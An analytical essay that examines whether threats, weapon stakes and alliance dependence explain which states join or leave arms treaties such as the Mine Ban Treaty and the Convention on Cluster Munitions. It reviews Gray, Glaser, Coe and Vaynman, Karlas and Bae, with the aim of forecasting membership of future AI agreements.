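# Predicting which states will join or refuse AI agreements from their security exposure

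## What counts as joining, and what counts as security exposure?

An arms agreement limits or bans a weapon only for the states that choose to join it. Some states join on the first day, some wait for decades and some never join. Political scientists have tested whether security explains the difference, looking at the enemies a state faces, the weapons it would have to give up and the allies whose protection it relies on. If it does, the same facts should help forecast which states will join or refuse an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

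The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. The treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them, and requires members to destroy their stocks and clear their mined land. Finland left the treaty on 10 January 2026, and Lebanon joined on 1 May. Lebanon was at war, and its government had for years named the security situation as the obstacle to joining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Finland was at peace but has a long border with Russia, and it left along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five tied their decision to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

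The rule that endangered states stay out of arms treaties fits Finland but not Lebanon. Perhaps the decision depends on how useful the weapon is to the state. Lebanon said in 2009 that it had never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and the mines in its soil mostly threaten its own people. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. Finland's leaders wanted mines as an option against an invading army. This explanation is plausible, but anybody could make it up afterwards, and two cases can't test it. A real test needs many states and a way to score each one on whether it joined and how exposed it was.

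### The steps of participation

A state can join an agreement in several ways, and some are much more burdensome than others.

A vote is the least demanding form of joining. Every year since 2018, the UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution urging all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey of states' nuclear policies, counted 41 states at the end of 2025 that had voted yes at their most recent opportunity but had not signed the treaty, including Lebanon, Egypt and Iran.

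Endorsement, meaning public support for a non-binding declaration, requires little more of a government. It creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores what it endorsed risks little beyond embarrassment. The texts from the REAIM summits on military AI are of this kind.

Signing a treaty has legal effect, but a weak one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty's own rules apply to a state only after ratification, when the state completes its domestic approval, often through parliament, and deposits a formal document. A state can ratify on the day it signs or decades later. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the mine ban, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, shows that Ireland and Canada signed and ratified on the same day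 in December 1997, while the Marshall Islands signed one day later and ratified in March 2025.

A state that never signed a treaty can still become a party by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Lebanon joined the mine ban this way, as did Finland in 2012, so a researcher who counts only signatures would record both as never having taken part. For some treaties, accession is the only way left for a non-signatory to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, closed for signature when it entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to the OPCW (2018), the body that oversees it.

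Withdrawal reverses the commitment. Finland gave notice that it was leaving the mine ban on 10 July 2025, and its membership ended six months later. Suspension is harder to classify. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban, which Human Rights Watch describes as only an attempt. Because Ukraine did not withdraw, a yes-or-no variable for membership shows no change, although Ukraine's policy on mines plainly changed. Careful datasets therefore record each step separately. *AMC Data*, an arms control collection from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, does this for signing, ratifying and acceding.

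The best evidence that signing and ratifying are different decisions comes from Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*. They followed 193 states and 52 treaties, all concluded between 1990 and 2005, up to the end of 2008. They proposed that diplomats who help write a treaty grow attached to the text and to the bargain they struck with their colleagues, so they press their governments to sign. Politicians at home then decide whether to ratify, and the diplomats have little influence over them. One of their examples is the convention against the financing of terrorism. Its signatories rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but many of the same states were slow to ratify it.

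Elsig and Milewicz measured a state's involvement by the size of its mission to the UN in New York. Each additional diplomat raised the likelihood of signing by 0.8 to 1.9 percent, depending on the model. These increases compound, so a state with 19 diplomats was between 1.14 and 1.37 times as likely to sign as a state with two. The size of the mission had no significant effect on ratification. For 13 prominent treaties, Elsig and Milewicz also counted the delegates each state sent to the negotiations. States with larger delegations were more likely to sign, but delegation size was linked to ratification in only one model. Established Western democracies dominate the top ten for signing, while the young democracies of Eastern Europe lead the top ten for ratifying.

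Governments presumably send big delegations to talks they already care about, so the diplomats' attachment may matter less than Elsig and Milewicz think. They answer that delegation size has little to do with a state's power (the correlation is 0.21), but a weak state can care a great deal about a treaty. Even so, a variable can predict signature and be useless for predicting ratification. Forecasting an AI treaty's members from a model fitted to endorsements of AI declarations is a longer leap than the one from signature to ratification.

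### The three parts of security exposure

Security exposure is how much an agreement could harm a state's security. It depends on the threats the state faces, its stake in the restricted capability, and its dependence on an ally that holds the capability. A statistical model can include these factors only as numbers, which measure each one incompletely.

Researchers usually measure threat in one of three ways. The first is to count militarized disputes, which the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of conflict data, defines as episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The second is to identify interstate rivalries, either by finding pairs of states with many such disputes or by using historical records to determine which states each government saw as enemies. The third is to check whether a state borders a hostile power.

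Counts of disputes cover only trouble that has already happened, so a state that deters a dangerous neighbour with strong defences will have few disputes and look safe. Borders hardly ever change, so they can't explain on their own why a state changes its policy. Finland bordered Russia both when it joined the mine ban in 2012 and when it left. Measures built on relations between states leave out armed groups, which matter a good deal in a country like Lebanon.

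Stake in the capability means stocks, production, past use and development programmes. Researchers often code it as yes or no, using lists that campaigners compile. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a charity that works with people injured by explosive weapons, reports 18 states that produce cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter many smaller ones) or reserve the right to produce them. Evidence of production in 2026 exists for only seven of the 18: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Romania, Russia and South Korea. A yes-or-no variable gives Singapore and Brazil the same value as Russia.

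A worse problem is that using the current list to predict membership is partly circular. A state that joins the ban on cluster munitions gives up the right to produce them, so "reserves the right to produce" partly means "has not joined". Measuring stake before the treaty opens would avoid this, but even that is hard for AI, because there is no stockpile to count and governments keep many military programmes secret.

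The usual measure of dependence is a formal alliance or, in nuclear matters, a place under a nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists 33 umbrella states: 29 NATO members in Europe and North America; Australia, Japan and South Korea, which have bilateral arrangements with the United States; and Belarus, under Russia. This measure is simple and sorts states well, since 31 of the 33 voted against the TPNW resolution in 2025. However, it misses looser ties. Micronesia opposes the TPNW and is not on the list, but the United States is responsible for its defence under a separate compact. Palau has a similar compact but is a party to the treaty, so even a better measure of dependence would not predict every state's position.

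Dependence can also change the terms on which a state joins instead of keeping it out. Canada ratified the mine ban on the first day, but attached a statement that merely taking part in operations alongside the forces of non-members would not count as assisting them in banned acts. Australia and the Czech Republic attached similar statements. The United States, the main ally of all three, has never joined. A model that includes only whether a state ratified will not capture this effect of the alliance.

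The three parts also tend to occur together. South Korea borders a hostile state, makes cluster munitions and relies on American protection. If most exposed states looked like South Korea, no statistical method could identify which of the three was keeping them out of a treaty. The informative cases are states that are high on one part and low on another, such as Lebanon, which faces a severe threat but has little visible stake in mines.

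### Logistic regression, survival analysis and the hazard

Suppose a researcher has scored every state and wants to know what goes with joining. Logistic regression is the simplest tool. It gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted scores for each state, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × threat + b₂ × stake + b₃ × dependence

Here p is the probability that the state has joined, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The computer finds the weights that best fit what states did. A weight of about −0.69 halves the odds. A state with an 80 percent chance of joining has odds of 4 to 1, and halving them to 2 to 1 lowers its chance to 67 percent. For a state with a 2 percent chance, the same weight lowers the chance to about 1 percent.

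This ignores timing, so Ireland, which ratified the mine ban on day one, and the Marshall Islands, which took 27 years, both count as a 1. Survival analysis keeps the timing. Medical statisticians developed it to study how long patients live, and political scientists use it to study how long states take to ratify. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a state ratifies in a given year if it has not yet done so. In the Cox model, which Elsig and Milewicz used, each characteristic multiplies a baseline hazard that all states share. A hazard ratio of 1 means the characteristic has no effect, and a ratio of 0.5 means it halves the state's chance of ratifying in every year.

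If a study ends in 2008, the method also records a state that has not signed by then as "not yet" rather than "never", which statisticians call censoring. One limit of the method is that it assumes a characteristic has the same proportional effect in the first year as in the twentieth. Researchers can check this assumption, and it held in the data of Elsig and Milewicz. Another limit is that, in its ordinary form, the method does not track states after they join, so it would count Finland's accession in 2012 as a success and leave out its later exit.

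Across 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, the baseline hazard in the opening year was about 0.018, meaning that of every thousand states that could have ratified a treaty that year, about 18 did. If the hazard stayed at that level for ten years, the chance that a state was still outside at the end would be 0.982^10, or 0.834, so 16.6 percent of states would have joined. If some characteristic, such as a hostile neighbour, halved the hazard to 0.009, 8.6 percent of the states with that characteristic would have joined after ten years. In reality the hazard rose slightly, to 0.023, for two years and then sank to around 0.01, which changes the shares to roughly 14 and 7 percent. In both cases, halving the hazard roughly halves the share of states that have joined.

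A hazard ratio that keeps states out of an unpopular treaty merely delays them in joining a popular one. Suppose the annual hazard of joining, the chance that a state still outside the treaty joins in a given year, is 0.20 (an invented figure). After ten years 89 percent of states have joined, and after twenty years 99 percent. If the hazard is halved, the figures are 65 and 88 percent. Forecasting membership therefore requires the baseline hazard as well as the effect of exposure, and nobody knows the baseline for a treaty that does not exist yet.

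### The treaties

The evidence comes mainly from these agreements.

| Treaty (year it opened for signature) | What it forbids | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | 189 (end of 2025) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | 193 (end of 2025) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five states it recognizes as having them | 191 (UN count) |
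| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), not yet in force | All nuclear test explosions | 178 (end of 2025) |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Making, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons | 74 (end of 2025) |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Making, stockpiling, transferring or using antipersonnel mines | 162 (May 2026) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Making, stockpiling, transferring or using cluster munitions | 112 (2026) |

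Even these counts involve choices, such as which date to use and how to treat states that signed without ratifying or later withdrew. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* record and the Ban Monitor both list 193 parties to the chemical weapons treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* record listed 73 parties before Ghana ratified in 2025, which brought the total to 74. The Convention on Cluster Munitions website (2026) lists 112 parties, 12 states that have signed without ratifying, and one that has withdrawn.

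The membership counts differ only for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN disarmament office's page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, lists 191 members, and the Ban Monitor lists 192. The Ban Monitor leaves out North Korea and includes the Cook Islands and Niue, which never joined in their own right but are covered by New Zealand's ratification. The UN's list includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status the other members have never settled.

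## Why might a threatened state refuse an arms agreement, or want one?

A state that fears attack has more use for its weapons than a safe state, so it loses more by giving them up. It also gains more if its enemy gives up the same weapons. Scholars disagree about which effect is usually larger, and so about whether danger should make a state more or less likely to join an arms agreement.

### The arms control paradox

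Colin Gray, a British-born strategist whose work influenced the US Defense Department, thought that a threat does more to prevent arms agreements than to encourage them. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Enemies therefore can't reach the agreements they need, and friendly states have little need of the agreements they could reach. He called this the arms control paradox and concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, 2020).

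On this view, states arm because of political conflicts between them. Each government builds the forces that its history and aims seem to require, and talks about missiles do nothing to settle the underlying conflict. Gray's evidence was the arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the long US–Soviet talks on nuclear forces. American negotiators wanted to steer the Soviet arsenal toward a design they considered stable. According to Payne, they mostly failed until relations improved with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which owed little or nothing to arms control. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, also judged that the political relationship had driven arms control "much more than the other way around".

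*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a study from the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, restates the case with more emphasis on cheating. Dodge argues that hostile governments ignore treaties that become inconvenient, while the United States keeps observing even the "spirit" of them. If Dodge is right, some hostile states will join serious agreements and cheat, rather than stay out as Gray's argument implies, and a list of members will make the cheaters look cooperative.

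The word "unimportant" also makes the paradox hard to refute. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty looks like an important agreement between enemies, but a follower of Gray can reply that the two were already becoming friendlier. Settling this would require measuring their hostility before the talks began, and even then, the talks themselves may have improved relations. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, takes the view that restraint and good relations can strengthen each other.

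### The rival gives something up too

The political scientist Charles Glaser took the other side in a 1994 article, *Realists as Optimists*. Like Gray, Glaser is a realist and assumes that no world authority protects states and that each must look after its own security. But an agreement also restricts the rival, so a threatened state may do best by pressing for limits, as Risse (2022) sums up the argument in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*.

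The argument rests on the security dilemma: when one state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and both may end up worse off. A state that holds back avoids this and shows its neighbour that it isn't seeking conquest. Glaser (*GW Research*, 2011) explains that whether a state should hold back depends on its goals, its power, how easily it can defend itself, and what it knows of the rival's motives. An ocean or a nuclear arsenal makes defence easier, so a state that has one can hold back more safely. If attack is easy and the rival looks greedy, an arms race may be the safest course left. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous* (Glaser, 2004) had already distinguished arms build-ups that suit a state's situation from those that reduce its security. Glaser therefore claims only that danger sometimes favours agreement, which is enough to contradict Gray.

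Glaser accepts that great powers have often behaved recklessly. John Mearsheimer, a more pessimistic realist, replied in *Realists as Idealists* (2011) that the first state to show restraint would be surrounded by others that might attack it anyway, so it would be wiser to gather as much power as it could. He also noted that Glaser's theory is about what states should do, and that what they have done often contradicts it.

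This last objection is the most serious for forecasting. Glaser himself judges that Germany was wrong to race Britain in warships in the early twentieth century, that Japan was wrong to race the United States at sea from the 1930s, and that the United States was wrong to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. A forecaster who assumed that each state would choose the safest policy would have been wrong about all three decisions.

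Risse extends the case for agreement to treaties open to every state, and argues that a threatened state can gain from one even if its rival refuses to join. Other governments can put pressure on the rival, and some treaties affect outsiders directly. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, must not export weapons that would undermine peace and security, so a state that never joined may find fewer sellers. A government can also arm itself while supporting limits. South Korea has modernized its forces against North Korea while backing arms control, and Iran, with Israel in mind, has campaigned for nuclear disarmament while exploring a nuclear option.

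Risse argues that a weak state threatened by a major power is in a worse position because major powers can shape an agreement to suit themselves or block it. North Korea complained that the Arms Trade Treaty did not balance the interests of exporters and importers. Two major powers can frustrate each other's manoeuvres, so Risse expects a major-power threat to reduce support for arms control only among weaker states. He tested this on votes in the UN General Assembly.

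### Why inspection often fails to solve the problem

If a state's choice depends on whether its rival complies, the obvious remedy is to inspect the rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or some 2.2 percent of global output. Two rivals that cut their forces together could save money and keep the same balance of power. Their failure to do so is usually explained by fear of secret cheating, but a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in, and with enough inspection neither side has to trust the other.

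Their model has two states. B could arm in secret, and A could respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives B better terms in whatever they are disputing. In slightly simplified notation, B has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is what a secret weapons programme costs B in one period, λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period, and τ is the chance that A detects it if it has not succeeded. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. B forfeits the reward if the programme succeeds, because the weapons then become public, or if it fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain. A needs a higher τ if B could build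 the weapons quickly or if they would greatly change the balance of power. That makes a ban on all nuclear weapons harder to police than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none.

If state A can watch state B closely enough with spies and satellites, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, who will see more than the restricted weapon. They may learn where B's defences are weak, and A may then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. B can therefore accept only limited inspection. Suppose, using invented figures, that A needs a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation, but any inspection that gives more than a 50 percent chance would expose B to attack. No level of inspection satisfies both states, so they make no deal. If they could design inspections that gave up to an 80 percent chance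 of detection without exposing B to attack, any level between 70 and 80 percent would satisfy both.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their model, hostility prevents agreement only when spies and satellites reveal too little to verify compliance and inspectors would learn too much beyond it. Gray, by contrast, thought that hostility was enough to prevent agreement.

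Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The tapes are good evidence that the regime feared inspections, but Coe and Vaynman also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. That plan would have given Iraq a reason to resist permanent inspection even if inspections had posed no risk to Saddam's life.

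Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never managed to limit aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making military ones, so only intrusive inspection would have worked. Britain resisted such inspection partly because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out.

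In the INF talks, American negotiators first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Relations were improving at the time, so the effect of better inspections can't be fully separated from the effect of better relations.

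The arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share is weak evidence of how many failed negotiations the problem explains, especially because Coe and Vaynman selected the cases. They expect the problem to be milder where a trusted third party inspects, where satellites can do the monitoring, or where both societies are open, and worse for weapons that are small or resemble civilian technology. They give cyber weapons as an example, and much the same applies to AI.

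### A rule for one state's decision

The arguments are easier to compare in a single formula. The rule below is only an illustration. None of these authors proposed it, and its numbers are invented. A state joins if

t(pR − C) + N > 0

where t is the level of threat, p is the chance that the rival also joins and complies, R is the gain from the rival's restraint, C is the cost of the state's own restraint, and N is the political benefit of joining, such as a better reputation. Let R = 10, C = 4 and N = 4.

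| | Low threat (t = 1) | High threat (t = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival unlikely to comply (p = 0.1) | 1 × (1 − 4) + 4 = 1, joins | 3 × (1 − 4) + 4 = −5, refuses |
| Rival likely to comply (p = 0.9) | 1 × (9 − 4) + 4 = 9, joins | 3 × (9 − 4) + 4 = 19, joins |

The rise in threat makes a state refuse if its rival is unlikely to comply, but makes the case for joining about twice as strong if the rival is likely to comply. The effect of threat changes direction where pR equals C, here at p = 0.4. Safe states join agreements that do nothing for their security because the political benefit outweighs a small military loss (4 against 3 in the top left cell).

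Gray and Dodge in effect assume that p is close to zero whenever t is high. Harold Brown described the Soviet Union as such a rival in 1979, in a remark Payne quotes: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". Mearsheimer's lone restrained state also faces such rivals. Glaser allows that p is sometimes high. Coe and Vaynman describe inspection as raising both p and C. If inspectors raised p from 0.1 to 0.9 but exposed enough secrets to raise C from 4 to 11, the result would be +2 at low threat and −2 at high threat, so the more threatened state would still refuse.

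Governments also try to write agreements that burden the rival more than themselves. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, calls this the pursuit of advantage and cites the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the wars. Unequal terms may undermine the agreement because they give the rival less reason to comply, and Japan did cheat on the naval limits.

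The rule can fit both Finland's and Lebanon's decisions. Russia has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so p was close to zero for Finland, which left when the threat grew. Israel is also outside the treaty, but Lebanon had little use for mines. With C = 0.5, p = 0 and t = 3, the result is +2.5, so the rule predicts that Lebanon joins. But these numbers were chosen to fit, so the match is weak evidence for the rule, which also doesn't explain why Lebanon waited so long.

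A better test is whether threat deters a state from joining mainly when its rival stays outside. A logistic regression can test this if it includes a term that multiplies threat by the rival's membership. The weight on threat alone should be negative, and the weight on the product should be positive. A researcher who omits the product will average over states whose rivals join and states whose rivals stay outside, and may find that threat has no effect even though it has opposite effects in the two groups. Membership is an imperfect measure of p, since Dodge may be right that some rivals join and cheat.

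### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a state as a single decision-maker, but governments contend with legislatures, arms manufacturers and campaigners, who may disagree about what the state gains. For example, the Obama administration supported the Arms Trade Treaty, but Risse notes that a Republican-led Congress prevented ratification.

The calculation also treats N as independent of t, which is wrong for a state that relies on a patron. Suppose the patron opposes the agreement and would punish the state for joining, so that N is −6. At p = 0.9 and t = 1, the result is −1 and the state refuses. If t rose to 3 and N stayed at −6, the result would be +9 and the state would join despite its patron's opposition. But a state in greater danger needs its patron more, so punishment would hurt it more. If N falls to −18, the result is −3 and the state still refuses, although its rival would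 probably comply. The threat isn't fixed either, because restraint may lower it, as Glaser argues.

Free-riding, which means enjoying a rival's restraint without giving anything up, is a bigger problem for the prediction. The rule assumes that the rival will show no restraint unless the state joins. If the rival has already joined and will comply anyway, the state gets R whether it joins or not. Joining then adds only the political benefit minus the cost, N − tC, which is 0 at low threat and −8 at high threat, so a high threat deters the state from joining even though its rival is a member. In a treaty with more than a hundred members, one small state's accession may do little to change its rival's conduct. The prediction should therefore hold best for pairs of rivals that each refuse to join unless the other does.

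## Which states joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions?

Nearly a fifth of the world's states are outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and more than two-fifths are outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions. With this many refusals to study, the two bans are a good test of how threat affects whether states join. The evidence suggests that threat keeps states out, but mainly when the weapon would be useful against the enemy they fear. A state's region also seems to matter.

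### Bans negotiated without the major powers

The older rules on such weapons come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. A few states that want to keep these weapons have repeatedly vetoed or stalled stronger rules, according to *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

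In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW and sign it by the end of 1997. The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for the mines defending South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

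The ban on cluster munitions came about in much the same way. Dissatisfied governments and campaign groups left the CCW talks in November 2006 and began their own, known as the Oslo Process. Two years later 94 states signed the resulting convention, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, which argues against American membership. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, points out that both bans spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

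This way of negotiating affects what the membership lists can show. Governments that already wanted a ban wrote the texts without having to win over the states most attached to the weapons. Docherty (2013) explains in *Breaking New Ground* that the cluster munition ban covers munitions that work as designed as well as those that fail to explode. A text that needed everyone's consent would have been weaker, and more of the exposed states would probably have joined it. The timing was also favourable, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, notes that treaty-making without the great powers began in a period of relative security after the Cold War. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a similar ban would spread as fast today.

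### Who stayed out

Landmine Monitor (2025), the mine ban campaign's yearly survey, counted 166 states in the treaty and 31 outside it in late 2025, before the recent withdrawals took effect. The 31 included the United States, Russia and China, as well as several pairs of enemies, such as India and Pakistan, North and South Korea, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. We would expect to see such pairs if neither side will give up its mines unless the other does too.

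Greece and Turkey, longtime rivals, joined the Mine Ban Treaty together. Their foreign ministers agreed to do so in 2001, and both governments deposited their documents at the United Nations on the same day in September 2003. One case is weak evidence, especially because relations between the two had been improving since 1999, which may have mattered more than the agreement to join together.

Threat explains the regional pattern less well. Only two of the 31 states outside the treaty, the United States and Cuba, are in the Americas. None is in sub-Saharan Africa, despite the region's many wars. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from 1998 to 2000 over a border that both sides mined heavily, yet Eritrea joined the treaty in 2001 and Ethiopia in 2004. Having a hostile neighbour was not enough to keep either state out for long.

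Europe is the most informative region for cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2025) status list shows 14 European states that had neither signed nor joined: Russia, eight of its neighbours (Azerbaijan, Belarus, Estonia, Finland, Georgia, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine), and Armenia, Greece, Romania, Serbia and Turkey. Norway also borders Russia, but it led the negotiations and was among the first to ratify.

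Ten of the 14 belonged to the mine ban at that time. These ten governments accepted a ban on mines but not on cluster munitions, even though they had the same neighbours in both cases, so threat alone can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that cluster munitions are more useful in a large war. A single rocket or shell can hit troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, which matters to a small army facing a big one. Antipersonnel mines are less useful. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross examined their use in 26 conflicts and found none in which they had played a major part in the outcome. The Red Cross wanted a ban, but a study for the US secretary of defence also found that the mines had only marginal value, and only in static defence.

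### Karlas's survival analysis

The most direct test of these patterns is political scientist Jan Karlas's *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (2023), which applies survival analysis to the CCW and the two bans. Karlas counts 197 states that could join each treaty. The shares below are calculated from the article's membership counts.

| Treaty | What it requires | Parties | Share of 197 states |
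|---|---|---|---|
| CCW (1980) | Limits on how states use certain weapons, with a choice of protocols | 125 | 63% |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Giving up antipersonnel mines | 164 | 83% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Giving up cluster munitions | 110 | 56% |

Karlas argues that an insecure external environment prevents or delays ratification, and that democracies and states in regions where many others have ratified are more willing to join. The treaties differ in how much security their members give up, and Karlas expects this to change the strength of the other effects. Karlas's wider analysis in *Multilateral arms control* covers 205 states and eight treaties, and its results support a very similar argument.

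External insecurity is the hardest of these factors to measure. Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly measured it by counting a state's militarized disputes. Karlas accepts that disputes can discourage ratification, but argues that a threatened state may want mines or cluster munitions even if it rarely gets into disputes. Finland is such a state, so if insecurity is measured by disputes, Finland's refusal to join the cluster munition ban would wrongly count as evidence that insecurity doesn't keep states out.

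The membership lists give some support to the idea that what a treaty makes states give up affects whether they join. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all belong to the CCW, which lets them keep their mines and cluster munitions, but have stayed out of both bans. Danger evidently deters these states only from weapons treaties that would take away something they expect to need.

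The CCW demands the least of its members and had been open the longest, yet it had 39 fewer parties than the mine ban, so the demands of membership can't explain the totals in the table. Many of the states missing from the CCW are small or poor countries with no use for the weapons it covers, and they would have given up almost nothing by joining. Apparently they stayed out because nobody gave them much reason to join.

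The regional effect may arise because governments copy their neighbours or respond to pressure from them, or because states in a region share reasons to join, such as peace or the harm that mines have done there. In the Middle East, low membership is partly a result of insecurity. If a model includes both regional ratification and threat, its estimate of the regional effect will therefore include some of the effect of threat. If region is left out, the estimated effect of threat may include some of the influence that neighbours had on each other.

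### Hostile borders and the landmine non-signatories

States use landmines mainly to defend a line, such as a border, so those with hostile neighbors should be especially reluctant to give them up. *Security and Human Rights in Conflict* (Bae 2003) tested this on 193 states. It is a master's thesis and more than two decades old, but its measure of threat suits landmines better than a count of disputes would.

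Bae recorded whether each state had signed the mine ban before it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Bae measured border threat as the total length of a state's borders with countries that it had fought since the Second World War or that were lasting rivals, plus any border between a communist and a democratic government. Other measures of exposure included military spending as a share of the economy and membership of an alliance with a major power. Because a mine cost as little as three dollars, Bae expected threat to matter most to poor states, which could not afford substitutes. The logistic regression therefore let the effect of each kind of threat vary with income.

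The results match the border theory. In a state with an income of $1,000 a head, each extra 1,000 kilometres of hostile border multiplied the odds of signing by about 0.28, which would lower an 80 percent chance of signing to 52 percent. The border effect was statistically significant up to an income of $6,600 a head, and the effect of military spending was significant up to $10,200.

The data are not enough to support Bae's conclusion that these worries weigh more on developing countries. Poor states with hostile borders did sign less often, but the thesis doesn't establish whether rich ones behaved differently. It included few rich states, so the estimates for them are very uncertain, and an effect that is significant in only one group may still be the same size in both. The model's direct tests of whether the effect changes with income are not significant for borders or for spending.

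Length is also an odd way to measure the threat from a hostile border. South Korea's border with the North is one of the most heavily mined in the world, but South Korea scores very low because the border is only about 240 kilometres long, while China scores in the thousands. Nearly 50 of the 193 states lacked some of the data, and Bae filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Signature is also a poor guide to ratification, as Elsig and Milewicz found for other treaties.

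The most surprising finding is that allies of a major power were more likely to sign, even though the United States, the main ally of most of them, refused. This runs against the idea that dependence on a major power keeps states out. Bae reports that an alliance raised the chance of signing from 60 to 80 percent for an otherwise average state. The 80 percent figure seems to be an arithmetic error, since the coefficient in the thesis (2.936) implies a rise to about 97 percent.

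Bae's explanation is that a state with a strong protector feels safer and needs mines less. Karlas doubts that superpower alliances, which encouraged states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could do the same for treaties on conventional weapons. Geography may explain the disagreement. Many American allies are in Western Europe and Latin America, where nearly every government signed. Bae's model has no variable for region, so some of the apparent effect of an alliance may be the influence of neighbours.

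### Could a campaign explain who joined?

In much of the literature on the two bans, security plays a smaller role, and states joined because campaigners changed what governments thought was acceptable. Campaigners called landmines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's history of the bans. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, treats the landmine campaign as a hard case for this explanation, because governments are expected to guard decisions about weapons closely. Price argues that networks of private groups taught states to see their security interests differently.

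The phrase "naming and praising" in Petrova's title suggests a gentler kind of pressure than shaming. A government that gives up a weapon early can get credit for leading.

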